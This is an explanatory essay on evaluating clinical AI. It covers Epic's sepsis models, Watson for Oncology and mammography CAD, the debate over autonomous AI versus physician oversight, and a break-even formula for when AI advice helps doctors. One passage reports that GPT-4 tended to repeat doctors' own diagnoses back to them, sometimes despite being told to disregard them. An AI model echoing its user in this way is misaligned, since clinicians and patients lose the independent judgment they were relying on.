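Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, name several likely causes. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise because of her own suspicion. Such a model can look accurate in a test while giving the doctor little new information. Another is that Epic's tests compared the scores with a measure of sepsis that was not based on clinical criteria.

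Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, and it outperformed the original in all of them. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. False alarms remained common, and when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get too many alerts. The study was not designed to show whether the new model saves lives.

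The problems here came from a weak model and a lack of local testing. Payment played no obvious part. Over-reliance is also an unlikely cause, because a model with seven false alerts out of eight is more likely to cause alert fatigue. The 2021 figures cover the model's scores but not the number of patients harmed because of them.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM made the most ambitious promise of the three, that hospitals without cancer specialists could draw on the expertise of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. It developed Watson for Oncology with the centre to recommend treatments for individual patients.

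Researchers mostly tested Watson by counting how often its recommendations matched those of a hospital's own doctors. This is a poor measure of benefit, because advice the doctors already agree with changes nothing, and counting disagreements doesn't show who was right.

In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from the company's cancer software, Watson for Oncology. According to STAT, doctors had trained the software largely on hypothetical cases instead of real patients' records. IBM later withdrew the product, and in 2022 it sold much of its health data business. STAT's reporting did not establish that the bad advice had harmed patients.

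The main problem with Watson seems to have been the model and how IBM had it trained. Local validation was also a problem, because advice that reflects one New York hospital's preferences may not suit a country with different drugs and guidelines. Little evidence suggests that doctors followed Watson blindly.

The three histories support different kinds of waiting. A hospital could have exposed the weakness of Epic's first model by comparing a few months of its scores with the hospital's own records. Specialists could have found some of Watson's bad advice by reviewing its recommendations for real patients. Only a large study of radiologists at work could have established the value of CAD, because that value depended on what radiologists did with the marks.

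### Why tools stay in use

CAD also shows that a negative study may do little to change practice. In 2007 Fenton said it was unfortunate that the software had spread so widely before anyone was certain of its benefits, according to Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*. Its use kept growing, and by 2012 radiologists in Lehman's research network were reading 83% of screening mammograms digitally with CAD. Lehman's group estimated that Americans were paying more than $400 million a year for it.

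Payment gave clinics a reason to keep CAD, but hospitals can keep a tool without that incentive. According to Epic's own figures, more than 100 health care organisations were still using its first sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the critical study of it. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version.

Relying on a tool also makes it harder to study. Wong and colleagues wanted to run silent trials of both Epic models, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. In the study by Lehman's group, the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD used it for a median of 93% of them, which left relatively few for comparison. The longer a hospital waits to test a tool, the harder it may be to find out what care would be like without it.

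Still, hospitals can abandon tools. Watson for Oncology fell out of use, and many hospitals replaced Epic's first model with a better one. But withdrawal can be slow, particularly when a tool is part of the record system or brings in money, so a mistaken release can do harm for a long time.

### Stronger models and the cost of delay

Supporters of early use reply that these tools were much weaker than current ones. CAD marked shapes on an image, and Epic's first model applied a fairly simple formula to a limited set of measurements. A modern LLM can read the whole record and give a reason that the clinician can check. Epic's second model also improved on its first, which suggests that an old tool's failures are a poor guide to how its successors will perform.

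They add that waiting harms patients whenever the tool would have helped. On the most optimistic view of CAD, the software would have found one additional cancer for every 1,000 women screened. The United States carries out roughly 30 million screening mammograms a year, so each year of delay would have left about 30,000 cancers to be found later.

But those early results were not repeated in ordinary clinics. The harm from delay depends on how much the tool helps, which nobody knows before a proper test, so an estimate based on the developer's hopes cannot settle whether to wait.

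The same problem weakens the argument that models are now stronger. The makers of the earlier tools also had encouraging results before release, from selected mammograms, Epic's own tests or agreement with cancer specialists. A developer's good results can be accurate. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86 for its second sepsis model, and Wong and colleagues found much the same. But Epic's first model had also done well in the company's tests, and it was outside researchers who showed which results were reliable.

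The relevant tests of LLMs are those in which clinicians work with the model. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a survey of earlier reviews, describes a 2026 meta-analysis of such studies. Some results favoured clinicians with an LLM, but the combined estimates were so imprecise that there might be no benefit in a new setting. Most of the models in such studies are older than those now on sale. The newest may well do better, but that possibility is a reason to test them and gives little support for using them untested.

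The weakness of the case for waiting is the amount of proof it would require. Fenton's group calculated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, to reliably detect CAD's effect on sensitivity. If regulators required evidence on that scale for every model, developers would usually have replaced the model before the results came in. A hospital can check a tool's output against its own records much faster, and after what happened with Epic's first model, it has little excuse for skipping this step. Showing that patients live longer or recover sooner takes far more time, and requiring that evidence before any clinician saw the advice would keep out good tools along with bad ones.

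## The case against keeping the doctor as the final judge

Both those who support releasing medical AI early and those who would wait assume that a doctor should have the last word. In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla challenged that assumption in *JAMA*. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that in the parts of medicine that consist of thinking, AI alone is likely to do better than doctors, whether or not they use AI.

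Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports a forecast that autonomous AI could be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. The forecasters believe AI already equals or beats doctors at five tasks: drawing the relevant facts out of a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They exclude surgery, childbirth and other physical work, which current robots cannot do on their own. Their conclusion, as epocrates quotes it, is more cautious than the debate about it suggests. They say the prospect that AI alone may soon give better care at these tasks "is unsettling but seems probable".

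Their most surprising claim is that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who corrects its work will probably make the results worse. Emanuel explained this to Southwick using an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Out of 10,000 patients, it is wrong about 10. If a doctor corrects half of those mistakes but also wrongly overrules 1% of the correct answers, she removes 5 errors and adds about 100. To do more good than harm, she would have to overrule fewer than one correct answer in 2,000.

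If the same doctor instead supervised a tool that is wrong about 30% of patients, it would make 3,000 mistakes and she would correct 1,500 of them. She would also change 70 of its 7,000 correct answers to wrong ones, but patients would still be far better off with her supervision. A doctor's veto can therefore help patients with one tool and harm them with another, even if she is equally careful with both. (The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 99.9%, which comes from Emanuel.)

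Some of those who wrote the essay would profit if regulators accepted its argument. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online primary care company that his son Neal runs. Curai treats patients with AI and keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings. These interests are a good reason to look closely at the studies behind the argument, though they don't refute it.

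### How AI performs on its own

Much of the evidence on the five tasks comes from simulations. Google's experimental system AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 159 scenarios, and expert physicians compared its questioning with that of human doctors. The experts rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the doctors. For taking a medication history, the figures were 68% and 45%.

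Other studies used difficult diagnostic cases. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. In another 56 cases, Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator found the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors, at a 19.1% lower cost per case. But those doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few doctors do in practice.

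In a more realistic study, Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview the notes that nurses wrote when 76 patients arrived at a Boston emergency department. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, the model reached the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors. The model's lead over the better doctor was about nine patients. The model also did not have to examine or question the patients, because a nurse had already done so.

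In a 2023 trial the essay cites, researchers randomly assigned people with type 2 diabetes to adjust their insulin with a voice-based AI or in the usual way with a doctor. The median time to reach the optimal dose was 15 days with the AI and more than 56 days with a doctor. This is good evidence for a narrow task with a measurable target, but we can infer little from it about how AI would handle a patient with unexplained pain.

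Emanuel's group acknowledges that in a few recent studies doctors matched or outperformed AI, for example in diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and in cases with unusual features. AI's lead on written cases is still large enough to take seriously. But these comparisons do not test the arrangement in dispute, in which a doctor sees the AI's answer and may reject it.

### What happens when doctors use the AI

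Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, came closer to testing it. In late 2023 they gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. They randomly assigned the doctors to two groups. One could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other had only the references. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

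The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so GPT-4 may have helped a little or not at all. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases, according to Sánchez. Its estimated advantage over the doctors working without it was 16 points, with a wide interval of 2 to 30.

Doctors with access to GPT-4 therefore scored well below GPT-4 itself. They could ask the chatbot whatever they liked or not use it at all, and nobody gave them its finished answer to accept or reject, so their lower scores don't mean they overruled it. The researchers suggested that doctors might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

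Doctors gained more from GPT-4 in a second trial, which dealt with treatment and other management decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors worked on five written cases, and half of the doctors used GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, reports that the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. But they did not outperform GPT-4 alone, as Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) note in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*.

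If doctors do badly with a chatbot because they don't know how to use it, a better design should narrow the gap. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested one in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), using the cases from the 2024 diagnosis trial. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, show where the two disagreed and comment on every diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors who took part between December 2024 and January 2025, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own and 43 gave theirs first.

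Doctors averaged 75% with the usual resources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of doctors who used it. Unlike the doctors in 2024, these doctors seem to have kept most of the AI's accuracy, but they added nothing measurable to it.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the AI second. No separate group worked without AI throughout, so some of these doctors' rise to 82% could have come from taking a second look at the case. The score for the AI alone is based on only 30 answers, too few to rule out a modest advantage over doctors with AI.

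The trial also showed that seeing an AI's analysis can make doctors' decisions worse. Doctors who had gone first improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases after seeing the analysis, but made them worse in 12. On those same decisions, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better than those who saw it second. One possible reason is that GPT-4 tended to repeat the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first and 3% of the time when the AI had. GPT-4 sometimes did this even when told to disregard the doctor's answers.

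This complicates the case for letting clinicians record their own judgement before they see the tool's advice. Doing so may keep them alert, as critics of early release hope, but it can also lead the tool to repeat the doctor's opinion instead of giving an independent one. A tool could avoid this by completing its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

### Evidence from other fields

Emanuel's group relies heavily on a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It compared the performance of people with AI against that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. On average the combination did worse, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

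The average covers two opposite results. When the AI was better than the people, the two together did worse than the AI alone, but when the people were better, the two together did better than the people alone. The essay's argument relies on the first result, but the second applies to most early tools, because doctors are better than they are.

A newer analysis also finds a loss. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents find studies, extract the results and update the pooled estimate with little human involvement. Its October 2026 estimate is −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. The loss may be larger than in the earlier analysis because human input reduces performance more as AI improves, but changes in the mix of studies could also explain it.

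Comparing a doctor-AI team with whichever of the two does better alone sets a demanding standard. In Everett's study, doctors using the AI did not beat the AI alone, but they did much better than they had without it. That improvement matters most to a hospital that cannot or may not use AI alone. Medical Economics also reports a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. Only a finding that the teams did worse would be a reason to remove the doctor.

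The essay compares medicine with chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For years afterwards people with computers could beat computers alone, but by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best of these teams. Medicine could go the same way, but the change would be harder to detect than in chess, where both players see the whole board and every game ends with a result. A doctor rarely sees everything that matters about a patient and may never learn that her diagnosis was wrong.

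### Dividing the cases

According to the essay, people can do worse with good advice than the adviser does alone because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so.

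Agarwal's group compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who gives each piece of evidence its proper weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by 16. The correct result is odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If she underrates the prediction and multiplies the odds by only 4, she ends at 50%. The radiologists made this kind of mistake, giving the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion.

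The radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious and the AI flags the image because of the same shadow, its warning adds little new information. A radiologist who treats the warning as independent evidence counts the shadow twice. She can therefore trust the AI too little in one case and too much in another, so telling her to trust it more would not solve the problem.

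Agarwal's group concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. For example, in a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays, the AI might be confident about 700 and unsure about 300.

| Who reads the images | Mistakes where the AI is confident | Mistakes where the AI is unsure | Total |
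|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7 | 60 | 67 |
| Radiologist alone | 21 | 30 | 51 |
| Radiologist with AI advice on every image | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| AI reads the 700, radiologist reads the 300 without advice | 7 | 30 | 37 |

AI advice on every image barely helps the radiologist, because the AI's poor guesses about the difficult images mislead her. Dividing the images between her and the AI works much better, even though the AI alone makes more mistakes than she does. But this works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which someone has to check on the hospital's own images.

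Everett and colleagues describe a similar approach to finding breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Researchers trained a model to do best on the cases pathologists find hardest and taught it when to hand a decision to them. Wachter forecasts a similar division of cases in radiology, with AI reading most scans and referring perhaps one in ten. Such a system acts autonomously for some patients and leaves others entirely to a doctor, so a department need not choose between giving doctors a veto over every case and having no doctor involved at all.

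### From written cases to real patients

By the time a case is written up, a doctor has asked the questions, examined the patient and left out much of what did not matter. Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when it starts from "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may then get in the way. But he doubts that AI can yet collect those facts from patients reliably. He cites an Oxford study in which AI was substantially worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case to it than when it received the written version.

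Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer him in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), which Wachter published on his own site. They object that the laypeople were describing somebody else's illness. One, for example, turned the worst headache of a patient's life into a "bad headache", which Emanuel and Baker-Butler think a real sufferer would not do. The objection weakens the study considerably, but it doesn't settle how well sick people can describe their own illness, since patients also play down symptoms or leave out something they think unimportant.

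Better evidence against keeping the doctor as the final judge comes from Zeltzer and colleagues, who studied 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient by online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made her own. On average, the doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's.

This comes closer to testing the doctor's veto than the vignette studies do, but doctors who had access to a recommendation may not have read it. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists further limits of what appears to be the same study. The patients used virtual urgent care and had simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary. The physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. In 21% of cases the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything, so a clinic that used this system without doctors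 would have had no answer for those patients.

Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, said the essay's claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not reflect real-world medicine. Emanuel concedes that only a few studies took place in real clinics. He says hospitals are reluctant to test AI alone because rules on liability, regulation and payment are lacking. But Zeltzer's study of visits shows that researchers can compare an AI's recommendations with a doctor's while the doctor remains in charge. Such a comparison cannot show whether patients would recover better with the AI alone, and none of the studies described here shows that for general care.

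The trials by Goh's and Everett's groups all used GPT-4. Models released since then reason much better, so AI's lead on written cases has probably grown, which strengthens that part of the essay's argument. But the trials don't show how doctors will behave with the newer models. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in such studies had never used advanced generative AI. In the 2024 diagnosis trial, 32% were using generative AI for the first time, compared with only 8% in Everett's trial. With more experience, doctors may learn when to accept the AI's advice. They may also learn to accept all of it, in which case they would no longer override its correct answers but wouldn't protect patients from its mistakes either.

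### The AMA's reply

The AMA rejects the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. According to TecnoAndroid, he also objects that several of the studies were simulations, not blinded experiments, and that not all of them support the claim.

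Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 US doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and possible heart trouble, together with the patient's heart tracing, and asked four multiple-choice questions. At first, only 12% correctly chose to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. After the doctors saw GPT-4's advice, their average score across the four questions rose from 47% to 65% when the actor was a white man and from 63% to 80% when the actor was a Black woman.

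The same study gives reasons not to let GPT-4 decide alone. The doctors had to spot a subtle abnormality on the tracing, whereas GPT-4 received a written description of it. When the researchers repeated the question with the version available in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, the same mistake most of the doctors had made. A hospital that relied on the tool could have received worse advice after an update it had not asked for.

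Whyte also objects that medicine involves more than diagnosis. The AMA says in its framework that physicians balance competing risks and adapt decisions to what each patient wants. A frail 90-year-old who has been correctly diagnosed with cancer, for example, still has to decide whether to accept chemotherapy. But a doctor can help her decide without having the power to change the diagnosis, so this objection doesn't justify a veto over every task.

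Wachter makes a related point with what he calls the doorman fallacy. People expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but doormen also take in parcels and listen to complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping doormen doesn't cause deaths. If doctors do make care less accurate, patients would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for the other things doctors offer. A hospital could avoid that choice by keeping doctors to talk with patients and removing their veto only where it does harm.

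In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies under which AI used in patient care should operate under physician oversight, JUCM reports. A doctor can oversee an AI without approving every case if she regularly audits a sample of its decisions and can stop the system when it goes wrong. She then has far fewer chances to overrule correct answers in individual cases, but can still catch a fault that affects many patients. On this reading of oversight, the AMA's wish for clinician-led care conflicts less with the essay's argument about overruling than the public dispute suggests.

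### What the argument means for early tools

The essay's argument applies only once AI alone is reliably better than doctors at the task. Many early tools, such as Epic's first sepsis model and the 2025 version of AI Consult, fell far short of that. Removing the clinician from either would have left nobody to notice what it missed. Emanuel's group does not propose removing clinicians in such cases, and the meta-analysis it cites is evidence against doing so, because people who were better than the AI gained from being combined with it.

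The few examples of autonomous care are narrow. The retinopathy system described earlier screens for one disease, and Utah's pilot covers prescription renewals. Renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen is much easier than diagnosing a new patient, so success in Utah would not show that AI is ready for the five tasks. Owens names Utah as a place where autonomous care may spread quickly without much regulation.

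Developers replace models every few months, so a tool can become good enough for the argument to apply without anyone at the hospital noticing. It may also become good enough at one task while remaining poor at another. Hospitals therefore need to score the tool alone, the clinician alone and the two together on the same cases, and repeat the test when the model changes. A trial that only compares clinicians with and without the tool can show whether the advice helps them, but it doesn't measure how the tool performs alone, so it can't show whether the clinicians' veto helps the patient.

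## How good an adviser must be before it helps

A hospital may not be able to tell whether a tool's advice will help its doctors just from how often the doctors and the tool are each right. It also needs to know how often the two disagree, which of them is right when they do, and how often the doctor then changes her mind.

### The break-even condition

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. The doctor forms an opinion, sees the tool's answer and then decides. If the two agree, she has no reason to switch, so the advice can change the result only when one of them is right and the other wrong. Four quantities describe what happens in those cases:

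- g is the share of all cases in which the doctor is wrong and the tool is right.
- h is the share of all cases in which the doctor is right and the tool is wrong.
- u is the chance that the doctor switches to the tool's answer when she is wrong and the tool is right.
- v is the chance that she switches when she is right and the tool is wrong.

The advice corrects an error in g·u of all cases and introduces one in h·v, which gives:

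change in accuracy = g·u − h·v

The tool therefore improves accuracy only if g·u is greater than h·v. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to compare ways of combining human and AI judgments.

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, say a doctor is right for 80% of patients and the tool for 85%. The example assumes that their errors are independent, so a case that misleads one is no more likely than any other to mislead the other. The tool is then right where the doctor is wrong for 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17 of patients (g), and wrong where she is right for 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12 (h). If she follows right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 30% of the time, she corrects about 10 errors per 100 patients and introduces nearly 4. Her accuracy rises from 80% to 86.6%, which is also higher than the tool's 85%.

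With a tool that is right about only 70% of patients, g falls to 0.14 and h rises to 0.24. The table shows her results with both tools and how they change if she responds to the advice differently.

| Tool's accuracy | Doctor follows right advice (u) | Doctor follows wrong advice (v) | Doctor's accuracy with the tool (80% without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 60% | 30% | 86.6% |
| 85% | 30% | 50% | 79.1% |
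| 70% | 60% | 30% | 81.2% |
| 70% | 60% | 50% | 76.4% |

The weaker tool can still help if the doctor rejects enough of its mistakes. The better tool can do harm if she rejects its good advice and accepts its bad advice. This could happen if its correct answers tend to be unusual diagnoses and its mistakes look like diseases she sees every week.

A doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad follows both equally often, so u equals v. The change in her accuracy is then u × (g − h), and g − h is the tool's accuracy minus hers. Her accuracy improves only if the tool is more accurate than she is, and even then it cannot exceed the tool's. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues prove a similar result in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) for people who see the AI's recommendation before forming their own opinion.

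The doctor's veto makes her more accurate than the tool alone if she rejects more wrong answers than right ones, that is, if h × (1 − v) is greater than g × (1 − u). In the top row of the table, she rejects 8.4 wrong answers and 6.8 right ones per 100 patients, so the veto is worth keeping, though it helps only a little.

### When the doctor and the tool make the same mistakes

The assumption that the AI's errors are independent of the doctor's is optimistic. A blurred X-ray is hard for both to read, and a model trained on doctors' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes.

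If the doctor and the 70% tool make independent errors, they are both wrong about 6% of patients. If they are both wrong about 14% instead, each is as accurate as before, but g falls from 0.14 to 0.06 and h from 0.24 to 0.16. A doctor who follows 60% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice would reach 81.2% accuracy in the first case but only 78.8% in the second, which is worse than the 80% she reaches without the tool.

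Shared errors also reduce the benefit of the better tool. If the doctor and the 85% tool are both wrong about 12% of patients, up from 3%, her accuracy with the tool falls from 86.6% to 83.9%. She still gains from the advice, but she no longer does better than the tool alone.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for numerical predictions. The more a person's errors coincide with an AI's, the more accurate the AI has to be, and the less accurate the person, before using the AI's signal is sure to help.

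Shared information does further damage if the doctor mistakes it for independent evidence, as the radiologists in Agarwal's study did. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who always makes this mistake. When the AI has little information that she lacks, it is always best to leave the decision to whichever of the two performs better alone. When their information overlaps moderately, a weak AI makes her decisions worse and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. These results are theoretical, and a doctor who learned to allow for the overlap would avoid some of the harm.

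Berger and colleagues propose that when a person and the AI disagree, a second person should decide without seeing the AI's answer. They compared this with ordinary AI advice in ten experimental datasets, four of them on skin cancer or colonoscopy. The second opinion gave better results in all ten, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. People who received advice kept their own answer too often, even when the AI was right. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, because people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes. The method needs another person in 22% to 49% of cases, which a clinic short of doctors may not be able to provide.

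### Measuring how people use advice

Appropriate reliance means following an AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures it with two rates. Relative AI reliance (u) is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one. Relative self-reliance (1 − v) is how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. Both rates leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice influenced the answer.

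Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on about 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake before and after seeing an AI's answer. Among those who received no explanation of the answer, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. They therefore followed wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they followed right advice, although the researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. People seem mostly to have kept their first answer regardless of the AI's answer. The AI was right about only half of the reviews chosen for the test, and people's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after they saw its answers. The break-even formula predicts a small loss like this when people cannot tell good advice from bad and the adviser is slightly worse than they are.

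A hospital learns much less from the overall rate at which people accept advice than from these two rates. Schoeffer and colleagues describe an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who accepts seven of its ten recommendations. If she accepts exactly the right ones, all ten decisions are correct. If she accepts all three wrong ones and rejects three right ones, only four decisions are correct. A developer that reports a high acceptance rate has therefore shown that doctors use the tool, but not that they can tell its right advice from its wrong advice.

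In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the top row of the table, the doctor follows the AI in about 48% of disagreements. A colleague who followed it equally often but at random would reach only 82.4%, and all of the difference between the two doctors' results would be discrimination loss.

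A hospital trying to improve how doctors use an AI's advice needs to know whether they follow it too often or follow it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would have done little good.

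Explaining the AI's answers may not help people tell right advice from wrong either. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples made people more likely to adopt right advice but also to abandon their own right answers, so u and v both rose in the break-even formula. Whether that helps depends on g and h.

A hospital cannot simply look up u and v for its own doctors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found only 22 studies that met their criteria for measuring appropriate reliance from people's actual decisions, and 20 of those tested novices. The studies had no agreed measure. Finding out how often doctors follow wrong advice takes experiments on doctors.

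### When some errors are worse than others

The formula so far treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. Talking a doctor out of a correct diagnosis of meningitis does far more harm than correcting an unnecessary prescription does good. If an introduced error is on average k times as bad as a corrected one, the tool helps only if:

g·u > k·h·v

With the 85% tool in the top row of the table, the doctor corrects 102 errors per 1,000 patients and introduces 36. The advice does more good than harm only if k is below about 2.8. If each introduced error is three times as bad as a corrected one, the 36 outweigh the 102, even though her accuracy rises by more than six points. For the 70% tool, with the same response from the doctor, k must be below about 1.2, so the introduced errors can be only slightly worse on average than the corrected ones.

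Weighting can also favour a tool that lowers accuracy. In the bottom row of the table, the doctor introduces 120 errors per 1,000 patients and corrects 84. If the new errors are mostly unneeded repeat scans and the corrected ones are missed cancers, k might be 0.1, and the patients would be better off with the tool. (They would also have to put up with the scans.)

Researchers can count errors in an experiment, but someone still has to decide how bad each kind is. Guo and colleagues' method allows for this by measuring losses with whatever payoffs the researcher assigns to the outcomes.

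### Alerts for rare conditions

Most alerts for a rare condition can be false, as the retinopathy example showed. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients (2%) have the condition, and the tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It correctly flags 160 of the 200 and wrongly flags 980 of the other 9,800, so only 14% of its 1,140 alerts are right. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here, because the tool is right about 89.8% of patients, while a program that never raised an alert would be right about 98%.

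Higher sensitivity would hardly reduce the problem. If the tool found all 200 patients, only 17% of its alerts would be right. If its specificity rose to 99% instead, it would raise 98 false alerts, and 62% of its alerts would be right.

These invented figures are close to real ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested Epic's second sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays, without showing the scores to the clinical teams. Patients developed sepsis in 3.3% of the stays. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 14.5% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. But it produces a new score every 15 minutes, so it can flag the same patient repeatedly. When the researchers assessed the predictions hour by hour, about 4% of alerts were right.

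A true alert corrects an error only if the doctor would otherwise have missed the condition. If doctors would have recognised 100 of the 160 correctly flagged patients anyway, only 60 of the 1,140 alerts can correct an error, about one in 19. If doctors act on 60% of those 60 alerts and on 5% of the 980 false ones, they find 36 more patients with the condition and treat 49 others needlessly. The alerts still do more good than harm if a needless treatment is less than about three-quarters as bad as a missed case.

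If alert fatigue makes doctors half as likely to act on any alert, true or false, they find 18 more patients and treat about 25 needlessly. The ratio of good to harm is the same, so the tool still meets the break-even condition. But patients get only half the benefit, and doctors are interrupted just as often.

One remedy is to raise the threshold for an alert. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier alert had raised so many false alarms that clinicians stopped paying attention. The hospital chose a threshold for the replacement that would avoid this, and sensitivity was 76%, short of the 80% target. Muting repeat alerts can do more damage. When the researchers testing Epic's second model simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the hour-by-hour area under the curve fell from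 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Early false alarms had probably silenced later alerts for patients who were about to develop sepsis.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts right and wrong answers but not the time doctors spend reading them. A doctor who needs 30 seconds to read and dismiss each of 1,140 alerts loses nine and a half hours that she could have spent with patients. The formula also counts advice as right even if it comes too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested Epic's first model in two county emergency departments and found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

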